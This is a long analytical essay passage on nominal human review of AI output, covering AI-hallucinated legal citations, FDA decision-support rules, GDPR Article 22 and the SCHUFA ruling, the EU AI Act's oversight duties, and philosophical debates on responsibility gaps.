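Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI hallucinations. In July 2025 it had 234 cases worldwide, 144 of them in the United States, according to EDRM's *When AI Policies Fail* (2025). By April 2026 it had more than 1,000, according to Above the Law.

The database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. Many of these people had no lawyer, so the total includes more than lawyers' errors. It leaves out errors that a firm caught before filing, that the other side never noticed, or that a judge noticed but did not mention in a decision. Nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write, so the count can't show what share of them contain errors.

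A more serious limitation is that some errors are much easier to notice than others. An opponent who searches for a nonexistent case finds nothing and tells the judge. But if a real case supports the argument less well than the brief claims, the opponent may just say that the brief misreads it, as lawyers have always said about each other's briefs. Even if the judge agrees, nobody will call it an AI error. Charlotin has a category for misrepresented cases, but subtle misreadings will mostly be missing from it.

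Opposing lawyers can't be relied on to catch even invented cases. In *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*, Amir (2026) reports that a judge removed lawyers from a case in June 2026 after finding that both sides had used AI to argue it.

### Cheap checks and costly ones

Anyone with access to a legal database can check within about a minute whether a case exists. Checking a quotation takes slightly longer, because the reader has to open the decision and search for the words. Checking whether a decision supports the point requires reading it and looking for later decisions that limited or overturned it. The table applies rough guesses at these times to the 27 citations in *Lacey*.

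| Question | Assumed time | For the whole brief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the case exist? | 1 minute per citation | 27 minutes |
| Does it contain the quotation? | 5 minutes per citation | 2¼ hours |
| Does it support the point, and is it still good law? | 30 minutes per citation | 13½ hours |
| Is a better case or argument missing? | Cannot be checked citation by citation | About as long as researching the brief from scratch |

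Half an hour of checking is very little for a ten-page brief, while Wilner's fees for dealing with the false citations came to about $26,100. Failing to make such a quick check is ordinary negligence at the very least, and the lawyers in these cases can't plausibly say that checking wasn't feasible. They had the database, the skill, the authority to change the text and usually enough time, so they were much better placed to check than the housing officer with 200 letters a day.

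Checking even a few citations would often be enough to reveal a problem, if the check went beyond whether the cases exist. In *Lacey*, nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, including two to cases that did not exist. A lawyer who fully checked five of the 27 at random would have had an 89 percent chance of finding at least one error. Checking only whether those five cases existed would have lowered the chance to 34 percent. In *Johnson*, all four citations that Reeves added to the first motion were false, so looking up any one of them would have revealed the problem.

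Many firms will no doubt automate the easiest check, which is for hallucinated citations. Products such as BriefCatch's RealityCheck already do this. They are useful, but a lawyer who sees that every citation has passed may read the rest of the draft less carefully. K&L Gates, after all, fixed only the two citations that Wilner had questioned.

Some evidence suggests that misread cases are common in AI legal research. In *Al-Haroun*, many of the real cases the solicitor cited did not support the points made. The withdrawn New Jersey opinion got the outcomes of real cases wrong. These are anecdotes, but Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested the problem more systematically in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025). They put about 200 legal questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which search collections of real legal documents before answering. Depending on the tool, between 17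 and 33 percent of answers were false or cited a source that did not support them.

Those tools seldom invented a case. More often, they misstated what a court had decided, presented one side's argument as the court's ruling, or relied on law that a later decision had overturned. The tests date from 2024, so the percentages are probably much too high for current tools. But the kind of error still matters, because invented cases, which are easy to catch, disappear first as tools improve. A lawyer who has learned to look for fake citations may find none and conclude that the draft is sound.

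A missing argument is even harder to find. Suppose the family that lost its rent support hires a lawyer, who has an AI system draft the appeal. The argument in the draft is that the city misread a payslip, and every citation is real and accurate. But the city also sent its decision after a legal deadline. That argument alone would have won the appeal, and the draft leaves it out. The lawyer can check every sentence and find nothing wrong. To notice the omission, the lawyer would have to work out the family's arguments before reading the draft, which is most of the work the AI was supposed to save.

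The other side won't necessarily help. The American Bar Association's model rules require lawyers to tell the court about binding decisions that directly contradict their client's position if the opponent has failed to cite them, but lawyers don't have to suggest arguments the opponent overlooked. The city's lawyers would therefore have no duty to point out the missed deadline, and the family might never learn that it had a better case.

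No good measurements exist of how often AI drafts omit a winning argument or how often the reviewing lawyer notices. Researchers could give experienced lawyers AI-drafted briefs with an important argument removed, and compare how many notice the omission with how many think of the argument when they write the brief themselves. That would also test a concern in the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, that a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts may become worse at noticing strategic omissions. The article offers no evidence about lawyers, but the concern is plausible because nothing in a draft prompts the reader to look for what is missing.

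AI may also make these checks easier. A lawyer can ask a second system to argue the other side, or to list possible grounds of appeal without seeing the first draft. Comparing the two lists takes a few minutes. If the second system finds the missed deadline, the lawyer can confirm it from the date on the letter. But if both systems overlook it, the matching lists give the lawyer even less reason to keep looking.

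## Laws that turn on whether a human really reviewed the output

Courts use Rule 11 to punish lawyers who sign without checking. Under other laws, how strictly an AI system is regulated depends on whether a person reviews its output. US medical device law and EU data protection law can exempt a system from stricter rules if a person does, so developers and deployers have a reason to claim that this review happens. Under the EU's AI Act, a signature usually doesn't exempt a system, and human oversight is one of the strict rules.

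### When medical software escapes the device rules

In the United States, software intended to help diagnose or treat disease is generally a medical device, and its developer may need the FDA's permission to sell it. In 2016 Congress exempted some *clinical decision support* software, which gives health professionals advice about patients. As FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains, software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

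- Inputs: it does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
- Information: it displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines.
- Recommendations: it supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- Independent review: it is intended to let the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it when they decide about a patient.

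The independent-review criterion matters most for sign-off. FDA recommends that developers meet it by stating who should use the software and for which patients, listing the inputs, and describing in plain language how they built and tested the software. The agency also recommends that the software show the patient information relevant to its recommendation and point out missing data.

FDA describes two similar programs that it treats differently because of what the doctor can see. One ranks chemotherapy drugs using a database of clinical studies, and the other ranks depression treatments in much the same way. The chemotherapy program is exempt because doctors can open the full study reports and see which studies best match the patient. Doctors using the depression program can do neither, so FDA considers it a device.

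### What changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on these criteria on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new version with a small correction on 29 January. Guidance doesn't bind anyone, but developers use it to decide whether they need permission. Critics, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, had complained that the 2022 version added conditions Congress had not written, according to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026).

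The largest change concerns software that gives a doctor one recommendation rather than a list of options. In 2022, FDA treated such software as a device. It still thinks the software fails the recommendations criterion, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes this as letting single-answer software count as exempt. Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) explains more precisely that the software is still a device and that FDA could resume enforcement at any time. FDA now takes the same approach to some risk scores.

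A good argument for the change is that padding a list with bad options helps nobody. But a doctor shown only one drug can only accept or refuse it, and in the drone experiment, people who could select only one action felt less responsible than people who could select from several.

FDA also moved most of its reasoning about urgent decisions to the independent-review criterion. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails that criterion because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the move changes little in practice, because failing any one criterion makes the software a device. Still, the rule fits better there, since the problem with urgent advice is the lack of time to check it. FDA has still not defined "time-critical". A program that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours is a device, while one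 that predicts "future" events may escape enforcement, and developers have to guess where the boundary lies.

FDA moved its discussion of automation bias to the same criterion. It thinks the bias gets worse in emergencies because doctors have no time to consider other information. Cooley objects that FDA cites only one paper, from 2004, which predates widespread smartphone use. The objection is weak because newer experiments also show doctors following bad advice. But those experiments reveal a problem with FDA's reasoning. Participants in the heart-sound study could replay each recording as often as they liked and still missed many of the system's errors. Doctors need enough time to review a recommendation properly, but they may not do so even when they have it.

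### An antibiotic adviser in eight versions

Suppose a company sells software that recommends antibiotics for hospital patients with pneumonia. The software compares each patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics with published guidelines, then gives the doctor a ranked list of drugs.

The software analyses no images or signals, so it meets the inputs criterion. Symptoms and guidelines are medical information, and a ranked list for a doctor counts as a recommendation. For independent review, the screen shows the guideline, the facts that the software took from the record and any missing test results, and the manual explains how the company developed and tested the product. The software is therefore exempt. Small changes can alter that:

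| Version | Status | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ranked list, with its basis shown | Exempt | Meets all four criteria |
| One drug, the only suitable one | Device, but FDA does not enforce the rules | Recommendations |
| One drug, though several would suit | Device | Recommendations |
| Also analyses the chest X-ray | Device | Inputs |
| Does not show which facts it used | Device | Independent review |
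| Raises an alarm for sepsis | Device | Recommendations and independent review |
| Sends its advice to the patient | Device | Recommendations |
| Ranked list, but the hospital allows two minutes per patient | Exempt | The hospital's workload is not part of the test |

A hospital's review could be nominal without anyone breaking the device rules. A doctor who spends two minutes on each recommendation approves 240 in an eight-hour shift. If it takes six minutes to compare a recommendation with the record and the guideline, the doctor can properly review only 80. The software remains exempt because the criterion is whether the developer intends it to make review possible. In its examples, FDA assumes that the professional "is expected to have sufficient time and training", but no one has to measure whether that is true at a particular hospital. FDA might be able to act if the developer advertised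 the product as a way to approve hundreds of prescriptions a day, since that would be evidence of a different intended use.

Nominal review is more harmful here than it would be with a regulated device. Exempt software reaches hospitals without FDA examining its safety, on the assumption that doctors will use their own judgement. If a doctor doesn't have time to do that, perhaps nobody outside the company has checked the software.

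The new guidance lets developers disclose less detail than before, and the FDA recommends putting the most relevant information first to avoid overload. Companies with trade secrets will welcome this, but it may also help doctors, who might read three lines about missing test results in a two-minute review but will not read five clinical studies.

FDA is considering a more graduated approach for generative AI. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes an August 2026 discussion paper on rating products on two scales: how independently a product acts, from giving information to acting without supervision, and how much harm a wrong output could do. Regulators would judge a product by what it does. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (Innolitics, 2026) explains that an instruction would still count as an instruction if the product added "talk to your doctor."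 The discussion paper proposes no policy yet. Some hospitals and doctors doubt they can do the checking that the present exemption relies on. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups are lobbying FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of these products, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them.

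### The credit score that counted as a decision

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. It must also provide safeguards. If it relies on a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to get human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

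An obvious way to avoid these laws is to have a person make the final decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, considered a version of that arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates scores predicting whether people will repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

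The court read Article 22 as applying when there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it affects the person legally or in a similarly significant way. SCHUFA clearly produced the score automatically, so the dispute was about whether a score could be a decision. The court held that it could. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. If a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself the decision.

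With this reasoning, the court largely avoided the question of what the bank's employee did, because the decision had already happened at SCHUFA and an employee who looked at the score afterwards could not make it any less automated. The court was worried about a loophole. If only the bank made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring to OQ, and the bank could not explain it because banks generally don't know how the score works. The housing department has the same problem, since its reasoning is in a contractor's software.

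The ruling did not outlaw credit scores. In its press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the court left the German court to decide whether German law contains a valid exception. The ruling also depends heavily on the finding about how banks behave, as a commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. A score that lenders treat as one factor among several may not count as a decision. It is less clear how the ruling applies when the software and the reviewer belong to the same organisation, because the court stressed that three parties were involved.

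A bank could try to exploit this by letting its staff approve, say, one in ten low-scoring applicants after a quick look at each. It would then no longer refuse "almost all" of them, even if the staff chose more or less at random.

How often reviewers agree with a system is also poor evidence of whether they review its output. In the model of the housing officer's day, 2 percent of 200 draft letters are wrong. An officer who checked every letter perfectly would approve 98 percent, while the officer with time for only 48 checks approves 99.7 percent. A regulator who saw only the approval rate could easily mistake one for the other. Time records or caseloads would distinguish them much better because they would show how the officers reach their answers.

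### What regulators mean by meaningful involvement

In its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017, revised 2018), the Article 29 Working Party of European data protection regulators said that human review must be meaningful, not a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR* explains that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by fabricating human involvement, for instance by having employees rubber-stamp automatically generated profiles.

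The housing officer passes part of this test, because the reject button works and the officer knows the rules on rent support. But the officer can't consider all the relevant data for more than 48 families a day, so the other 152 letters should count as solely automated decisions. A US judge reasoned similarly about Cigna's promise that medical directors would decide claims.

The city could still look compliant. It could write a policy giving the officer full authority to reject drafts, keep a training certificate on file, put the family's documents one click away and log every approval. The records would be accurate but wouldn't show whether the officer had opened the documents.

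The GDPR requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate that it complies, so a regulator can ask for timestamps and caseloads, the sort of evidence that journalists obtained about Cigna only through leaks. But someone has to ask for it. The duty to tell people about automated decisions, and to explain the logic behind them, applies mainly to decisions that fall under Article 22. A city that classifies its letters as human decisions won't send that information, so the family that receives one has no reason to suspect that a machine decided. The deployer makes the classification first, and if it is wrong, the people best placed to challenge it are unlikely to find out.

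### Britain's new wording

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but replaced it on 5 February 2026. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025), a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by *profiling*, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. Parliament put the regulators' idea into the statute but did not define "meaningful". Ministers can specify what does or does not count by making regulations, subject to Parliament's approval.

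The same section contains a much weaker test for the intelligence services, one that doesn't require human involvement to be "meaningful". Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. By that standard, none of the housing officer's 200 letters would be entirely automated, because the officer has an opportunity to reject each one.

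The Act also makes solely automated decisions generally lawful with safeguards. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The organisation must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected that for all other decisions, the change removes people's right not to have computers make significant decisions about them without meaningful human involvement.

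Despite that loss, the new rule has the advantage of giving an organisation that can lawfully automate less reason to pretend that a person reviewed everything. Suppose a British housing department admitted that its 200 letters were automated, and 5 percent of families asked for a human to look again. The officer could review those ten letters properly in an hour and forty minutes, leaving time to check 38 others at random. If families with wrong letters were no more likely to ask than anyone else, the officer would catch about 0.7 errors a day, the same as before. If half of the families with wrong letters asked, the officer would catch about 1.7.

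Those figures depend on the officer still being able to put things right. A family may lose its home while it waits, and some people will not realise that the letter is wrong. The second review could also be nominal. If a police force is exempt from these safeguards, for instance to avoid obstructing an investigation, the Act requires it to reconsider the decision as soon as it reasonably can, with "meaningful" human involvement. For ordinary organisations the wording is only "human intervention", so an official who glanced at the complaint and confirmed the refusal might claim to have intervened. Ministers can tighten this through regulations, and the UK's data protection regulator began consulting on new guidance in March 2026.

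Human review is now a task in its own right for public bodies, as well as a way to classify decisions. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by London's Office of Technology and Innovation and the law firm Shoosmiths on automated decisions, advises that review be timely, meaningful and competent. The EU may keep its stricter rule, Article 22. The European Commission proposed loosening it in November 2025, but an early compromise text among member states dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*.

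### Oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has its strictest requirements for *high-risk* systems. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, so the requirements would cover the housing department's software if the city were in the EU. A developer can argue that a system is exempt because it only performs a narrow or preparatory task, but not if the system profiles people. Software that evaluates a family's finances does profile people, so the officer's signature would not take it out of the high-risk category.

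Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. It applies mainly to the *provider*, the Act's term for the company that develops a system or puts its name on it. The provider must build oversight measures into the product where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures have to suit the risk, the context and how autonomous the system is. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

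- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- interrupt it safely, with a stop button or something similar

Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. This is the closest the article comes to requiring an actual check of each output.

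Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could reasonably include enough time, but the Act sets no maximum caseload or minimum time per case. A company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

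These rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to delay them to fixed dates. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as employment, credit and public benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*, and lawmakers intended to finish before the original August date. Deployers therefore have at least another year to prepare, and no court has yet had to decide what effective oversight means.

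### Can anyone enforce awareness of bias?

The AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias, a finding from psychology rather than a legal concept. But it requires only that overseers can remain aware of the bias, not that they resist it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine how regulators could enforce this requirement. They see several difficulties, including that the duty falls mainly on providers, although the bias also depends on the deployer's working conditions. They question whether the law should have regulated the risk of bias directly instead of requiring awareness, and propose that the technical standards under the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI.

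Their criticism is persuasive, because awareness is easy to provide and may not achieve much. A provider could put a warning about over-reliance at the top of the screen, and the overseer could read it and still rely too much on the output. Even a 20-hour course in AI literacy did not fully protect physicians from a language model's wrong suggestions.

A stronger duty would also be hard to enforce case by case. If a doctor accepts a wrong diagnosis from an AI system, automation bias may be the cause, but the doctor might have made the same mistake alone. Researchers detect the bias by comparing many decisions made with and without the system's advice, and a court examining one patient's file can't make that comparison.

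A regulator could instead test the whole arrangement by requiring the provider or deployer to plant known errors among ordinary cases and report how many the reviewers catch under their normal workload. If they caught 35 of 50, the true detection rate would probably lie between 56 and 81 percent, which is precise enough to show whether review has any effect. Reviewers might take more care if they knew about the planted errors, but that would hardly be a drawback if the test were permanent. Article 14 does not expressly require such a test, though the standards could.

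Without one, the housing department could fairly easily comply on paper. The provider would supply a manual, a warning about automation bias, an explanation beside each draft and a working reject button. The city would choose an experienced officer and send them on a course, but the officer would still approve 200 letters a day.

### What each test looks at

| | US exemption for decision support | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act Article 14 |
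| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it mainly depends on | The software's intended use and what it shows the professional | What the reviewer does, and how far the output settles the result | How the provider designed the system |
| Who has to comply | The developer | The organisation that makes the decision, which can include the producer of a score | The provider, with related duties for the deployer |
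| What human review achieves | Helps the software avoid device regulation | Takes the decision outside the article | Fulfils a duty, but usually does not change the system's category |
| How review can be nominal on paper | The doctor can open the sources but has no time to | A qualified reviewer logs approvals without reading the files | Overloaded staff have a warning and an override button that they rarely use |

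Article 22 fits the officer's situation best, because it depends on how a particular decision was made. That also makes it the hardest to enforce, because the evidence is spread across thousands of approvals in the deployer's records. A regulator can check a product's design or stated purpose once, before anyone uses it, but will learn little from that check about the workload, which the deployer sets later and can change at any time.

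The US exemption has the greatest mismatch between the party the law regulates and the party with control. The developer decides what the screen shows, but the hospital decides how many screens a doctor sees in a day, and that number does not affect the software's status. The AI Act gives duties to both, but its rules for deployers deal much more with who the reviewer is than with how much work they have. California's SB 1120 lists what a clinician must consider before denying care, but it does not limit caseloads either.

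A deployer should already know how many outputs each reviewer approves in a day and how many minutes a proper check takes, and regulators could use these two numbers to assess workload. The housing department's officer has 2.4 minutes for a ten-minute check, so most of the review is nominal, even if the policy, training records and screen design look sound. Having enough time would prove less, because an officer with ten minutes for every letter might still look at the draft and never open the file.

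## Who is responsible when the reviewer could not have checked

Comparing a reviewer's caseload with the time a proper check takes can show that a review was nominal, but not who should answer for an error that got through. That depends on whether the reviewer could have found the error, whether they knew that they couldn't, whether they could refuse to sign, who set the pace of work, and who gained.

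| Who signed | Could they have found the error? | Did they know they could not? | Could they refuse? | Who set the pace? | Who gained? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Housing officer | In 48 of 200 letters a day | Yes | Only by risking the job | The city | The city |
| Cigna's medical directors, on ProPublica's account | Not at a second per claim | Yes | Perhaps, at a cost to their scorecards | Cigna | Cigna, or employers that funded the plans |
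| Utah's doctors in phase one | Only if the chatbot's notes showed it | In part, since some wanted laboratory results | Yes | Not public | Doctronic, and patients spared a visit |
| Amazon's engineer in March | In principle, by finding the outdated page | Probably not | Unclear | Amazon | Amazon |
| Hobbyist who signs a kernel patch | With enough study | Yes, if they did not understand the code | Yes, at no cost | The hobbyist | The hobbyist, in reputation |
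| Lawyer who signed in *Johnson* | Yes, within minutes | Does not apply | Probably | The lawyers | The partner who saved research time |

The lawyers in *Johnson* could have looked up the citations, so their case is ordinary negligence. The hobbyist chose the task, set the pace and decided to sign, so there is also little doubt about who is responsible. At Cigna, Amazon and the housing department, an organisation set the pace and got most of the benefit, while an employee approved the work or made the mistake.

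Reviewers who know they can't check the work can't plead ignorance, so their defence has to be that they had no real choice. The housing officer is in this position, because anyone who approves 200 letters a day knows they haven't read most of them. Participants in the heart-sound experiment can plead reasonable ignorance, because the researchers had told them that the system was reliable.

When nobody seems responsible for a harm, *Closing the Responsibility Gap* would assign responsibility mainly to people who had "prerequisite control" and expected to benefit personally. Under that rule, whoever set the number of letters would be held responsible before the officer. The rule works less well where managers earn a fixed salary and the savings go to taxpayers, because the people with control don't benefit personally.

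### Tracing and the employee who could not refuse

Under tracing, the officer would be to blame for taking or keeping a job in which proper checking was impossible. This is fair only if the danger was foreseeable, as it is to a driver who chooses to drink. Suppose the officer joined when the department sent 40 letters a day, which left time to check them all, and the city later bought the software and raised the number to 200. The officer could not have foreseen the harm when accepting the job, so the blame can't be traced to that choice. Someone who took the job last month, knowing the workload and having other offers, is easier to blame.

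The officer also chose to keep coming to work after the workload rose. If the city would have replaced the officer the next day, refusing would have cost the officer a salary, and the family would still have lost its home.

"Someone else would have done it" is normally a poor excuse, since a hired thief could say the same. But theft is wrong whoever does it, while approving a letter that is 98 percent likely to be right is not obviously wrong in itself. Approving the letter becomes wrong if it tells the family something the officer knows is false, such as that an official has examined their documents. According to ProPublica, Cigna's medical directors signed letters like this, so they deserve some blame even if Cigna could have replaced them within a day.

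An employee who can't refuse the work can usually still report the problem and choose what to check. The officer can tell the manager in writing that 152 letters a day go out unchecked. The officer can also use the 48 checks on refusals first, because a family can lose its home over a wrong refusal, while a wrong approval mostly costs the city money. If the day's letters include 48 refusals or fewer, the officer can check them all. An officer who never raised the problem and checked letters in the order they arrived deserves some blame for that, though much less than for causing an eviction.

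Most of the blame moves to the manager once they have the warning. Even without it, the manager can easily work out that 200 ten-minute checks don't fit into a day.

In practice, blame may go to the person closest to the decision. In *The Decision No One Authored*, Walton (2026) imagines a recruiter who chooses candidates from an AI system's ranking. The firm trained the system on its past hires to predict "high performers". The recruiter can override any ranking but never decided what a high performer is, and perhaps nobody else did either. Walton distinguishes an attributive gap, where no person is connected closely enough to the outcome to bear responsibility, from an answerability gap, where many people are connected to it but none of them exercised judgement about the standard behind the decision. Walton argues that blame then falls on the front-line approver, who is the easiest to replace.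 The firm can dismiss and replace that person without changing anything else.

More time would not solve this problem. If the contractor's software treats a one-off bonus as regular income, an officer with ten minutes for every letter may compare the draft with the payslip, find that the figures match, and approve a bad decision. Someone other than the officer probably decided what counts as income.

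Walton's claim about who ends up being blamed rests on a hypothetical example, and the real cases are more mixed. Policyholders sued Cigna but none of its doctors, and Amazon did not name an engineer. In *Johnson*, the judge punished a partner and the head of a practice group as well as the lawyer who signed.

### Does a gap exist at all?

Some philosophers think there is no responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that moral responsibility is flexible enough to deal with new technology. Danaher (2022) summarises the argument as a dilemma in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. If we can trace a machine's action back to a person, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If we can't, nobody is a fitting target for blame, so it is a mistake to demand one, and there is still no gap. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous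 Technologies* (2025) also concludes that autonomous AI does not cause a responsibility gap.

The dilemma is convincing about blame. If nobody did wrong, the family has no good reason to be angry with any particular person. But the family also wants to know why the city refused its claim, and it needs somewhere to live. Those demands are legitimate whether or not anyone deserves blame. Tigard's argument therefore shows at most that there are no gaps in blameworthiness. It doesn't settle who owes the family an explanation or who should pay.

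Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, is willing to accept that gaps occur, but asks when they occur and why they matter. He defines a gap as a situation in which a machine's autonomy makes it unfair to blame anyone for what the machine did. If an engineer sends out a self-driving vehicle whose behaviour she can't predict, without trying to reduce the risks, and it injures bystanders, she is obviously to blame because she was careless. Gaps can therefore arise only where nobody was careless or malicious, and Königs complains that believers in gaps have not described such situations clearly.

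By that definition, the housing department has had no responsibility gap so far. The officer escapes blame because of the workload rather than the machine's autonomy, and whoever set the workload was careless. Cigna's system only looks up codes, so it has no autonomy.

The kind of situation Königs asks for can arise in a more careful city. Suppose it employs five officers, who check all 200 letters and catch 70 percent of the errors. If four letters a day are wrong, an average of 1.2 still go out. The city knows this, and it has good evidence from comparing results that its former clerks made more mistakes. Nobody here seems careless. A clerk who misread a payslip could at least say how it happened, but now no person made the mistake, and the officer who missed it did a reasonable job.

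Königs's second point, though, is that such gaps don't look very alarming. People worry that if nobody is responsible, nobody has a reason to be careful. He argues that careless people remain blameworthy, so it is still fair to blame them, make them pay compensation or punish them. All three therefore remain as incentives to be careful.

Königs is right about what would be fair, and claims no more than that, but incentives depend on what people expect to happen. A manager who sets an impossible workload has little to fear if nobody finds out, and a signature on every letter makes the manager's carelessness harder to see. Königs also deliberately leaves out the problem of many hands, where each of many people contributes a little. Several of the cases here look more like that problem than like the case of an unpredictable robot.

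Königs also answers Robert Sparrow's argument that killing enemies with autonomous weapons treats them like vermin if no person is responsible for their deaths. He replies that expressing respect matters little compared with saving even one life, that there are other ways to express respect, and that what an action expresses is partly a convention we can change. He applies the same reply to harm outside war. Most families would presumably prefer a system that makes fewer mistakes to one that always leaves someone to blame. A city can still show respect by explaining and correcting its mistake, even if no one is to blame.

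Champagne (2025), in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, objects that Königs contradicts himself. He argues that a responsibility gap is a problem by definition, just as a calamity must bother someone to be a calamity. If it is good to be able to assign responsibility, he reasons, it must be bad to be unable to. He adds that people who release a truly autonomous robot can't foresee or limit what it does, so it makes no sense to call them careless.

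The argument from definitions shows only that a gap is bad in some respect. Königs claims that it is not bad enough to worry much about, and a definition can't settle that. The point about autonomy doesn't apply to AI that drafts letters or code. The city can't predict which payslip the software will misread, but it can measure how often this happens, test a new version and hire more checkers. But Champagne usefully concludes that pressure on companies has to come before they release a system.

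Different terms might settle part of this dispute. In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), Veluwenkamp calls the current concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes replacing it with two concepts, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". The second describes the housing department well. The city controls the workload while the officer's name is on the letter, and this is more of a problem than nobody being responsible.

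### Gaps that might be welcome

Danaher goes further than the sceptics and welcomes some responsibility gaps. He bases his argument on tragic choices, where a person can't meet one obligation without failing another. For example, a doctor has two dying patients, aged 80 and 50, and can save only one. The doctor may have a good reason for the choice but will still have let someone die.

He describes three ways of coping. People can tell themselves that the choice was not tragic, hand it to someone else, or make it and live with the guilt. Handing it to others often just moves the distress to them, as when content moderators look at disturbing posts so that users don't have to. A machine could take over such choices without suffering, but this helps only if we accept the gap and don't look for a person to hold responsible for the result.

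Danaher limits the argument to tragic choices and to systems that are reliable and take account of the competing moral claims. He warns that people who are too eager to fill a responsibility gap can end up punishing a scapegoat, and cites Elish's moral crumple zone as an example.

There was a right answer about the payslip and the software got it wrong, so that was not a tragic choice. The city would face a tragic choice if it had 100 flats and 300 families with equally strong claims, because whoever chose would fail 200 families. A reliable system, or a lottery, could spare an official from deciding which ones. If the city then makes the officer sign all 200 refusals, it puts the burden back on the officer without giving them any say. Danaher's argument therefore counts against sign-off in such cases. It does not excuse the city for having only 100 flats if it could have built more.

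Ezio Di Nucci, whose objection Danaher discusses, thinks that delegation never reduces the delegator's responsibility. On his view, if a hospital's managers let a machine divide the budget between treatments and something goes wrong, they are as responsible as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher answers that choosing a good decision-maker can be blameless even when the resulting decision is painful, and that it is often unfair to hold anyone responsible for a tragic choice. Most of that answer applies only to tragic choices. For ordinary errors, Di Nucci's view is more plausible, and it implies that the organisation that decided to use the system is responsible.

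### What it takes for an organisation to answer

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that AI produces an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) develop the idea in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* for AI agents that act too often for anyone to approve each step. In their example, an agent that handles a research leader's email, dozens of items an hour, forwards an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person. The leader has to explain what instructions the agent had and how often she inspected its work. If the instructions were sound and the software failed to follow them, the company that built it has to answer too.

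Baum and colleagues reject the assumption that holding one party more responsible makes another less so. The leader and the company can each be fully answerable for the same mistake. This helps correct arguments about sign-off, which often assume that if the officer is responsible, the city is not.

They also argue that the deployer has its own duty to appoint a competent overseer, and the provider a duty to supply a system that people can oversee. A system that can't meet that standard should not be used yet. However, their account covers one person supervising one or more agents, and they say it needs more work before it applies to institutions or to several people sharing oversight. It therefore supports conclusions about the city only by analogy.

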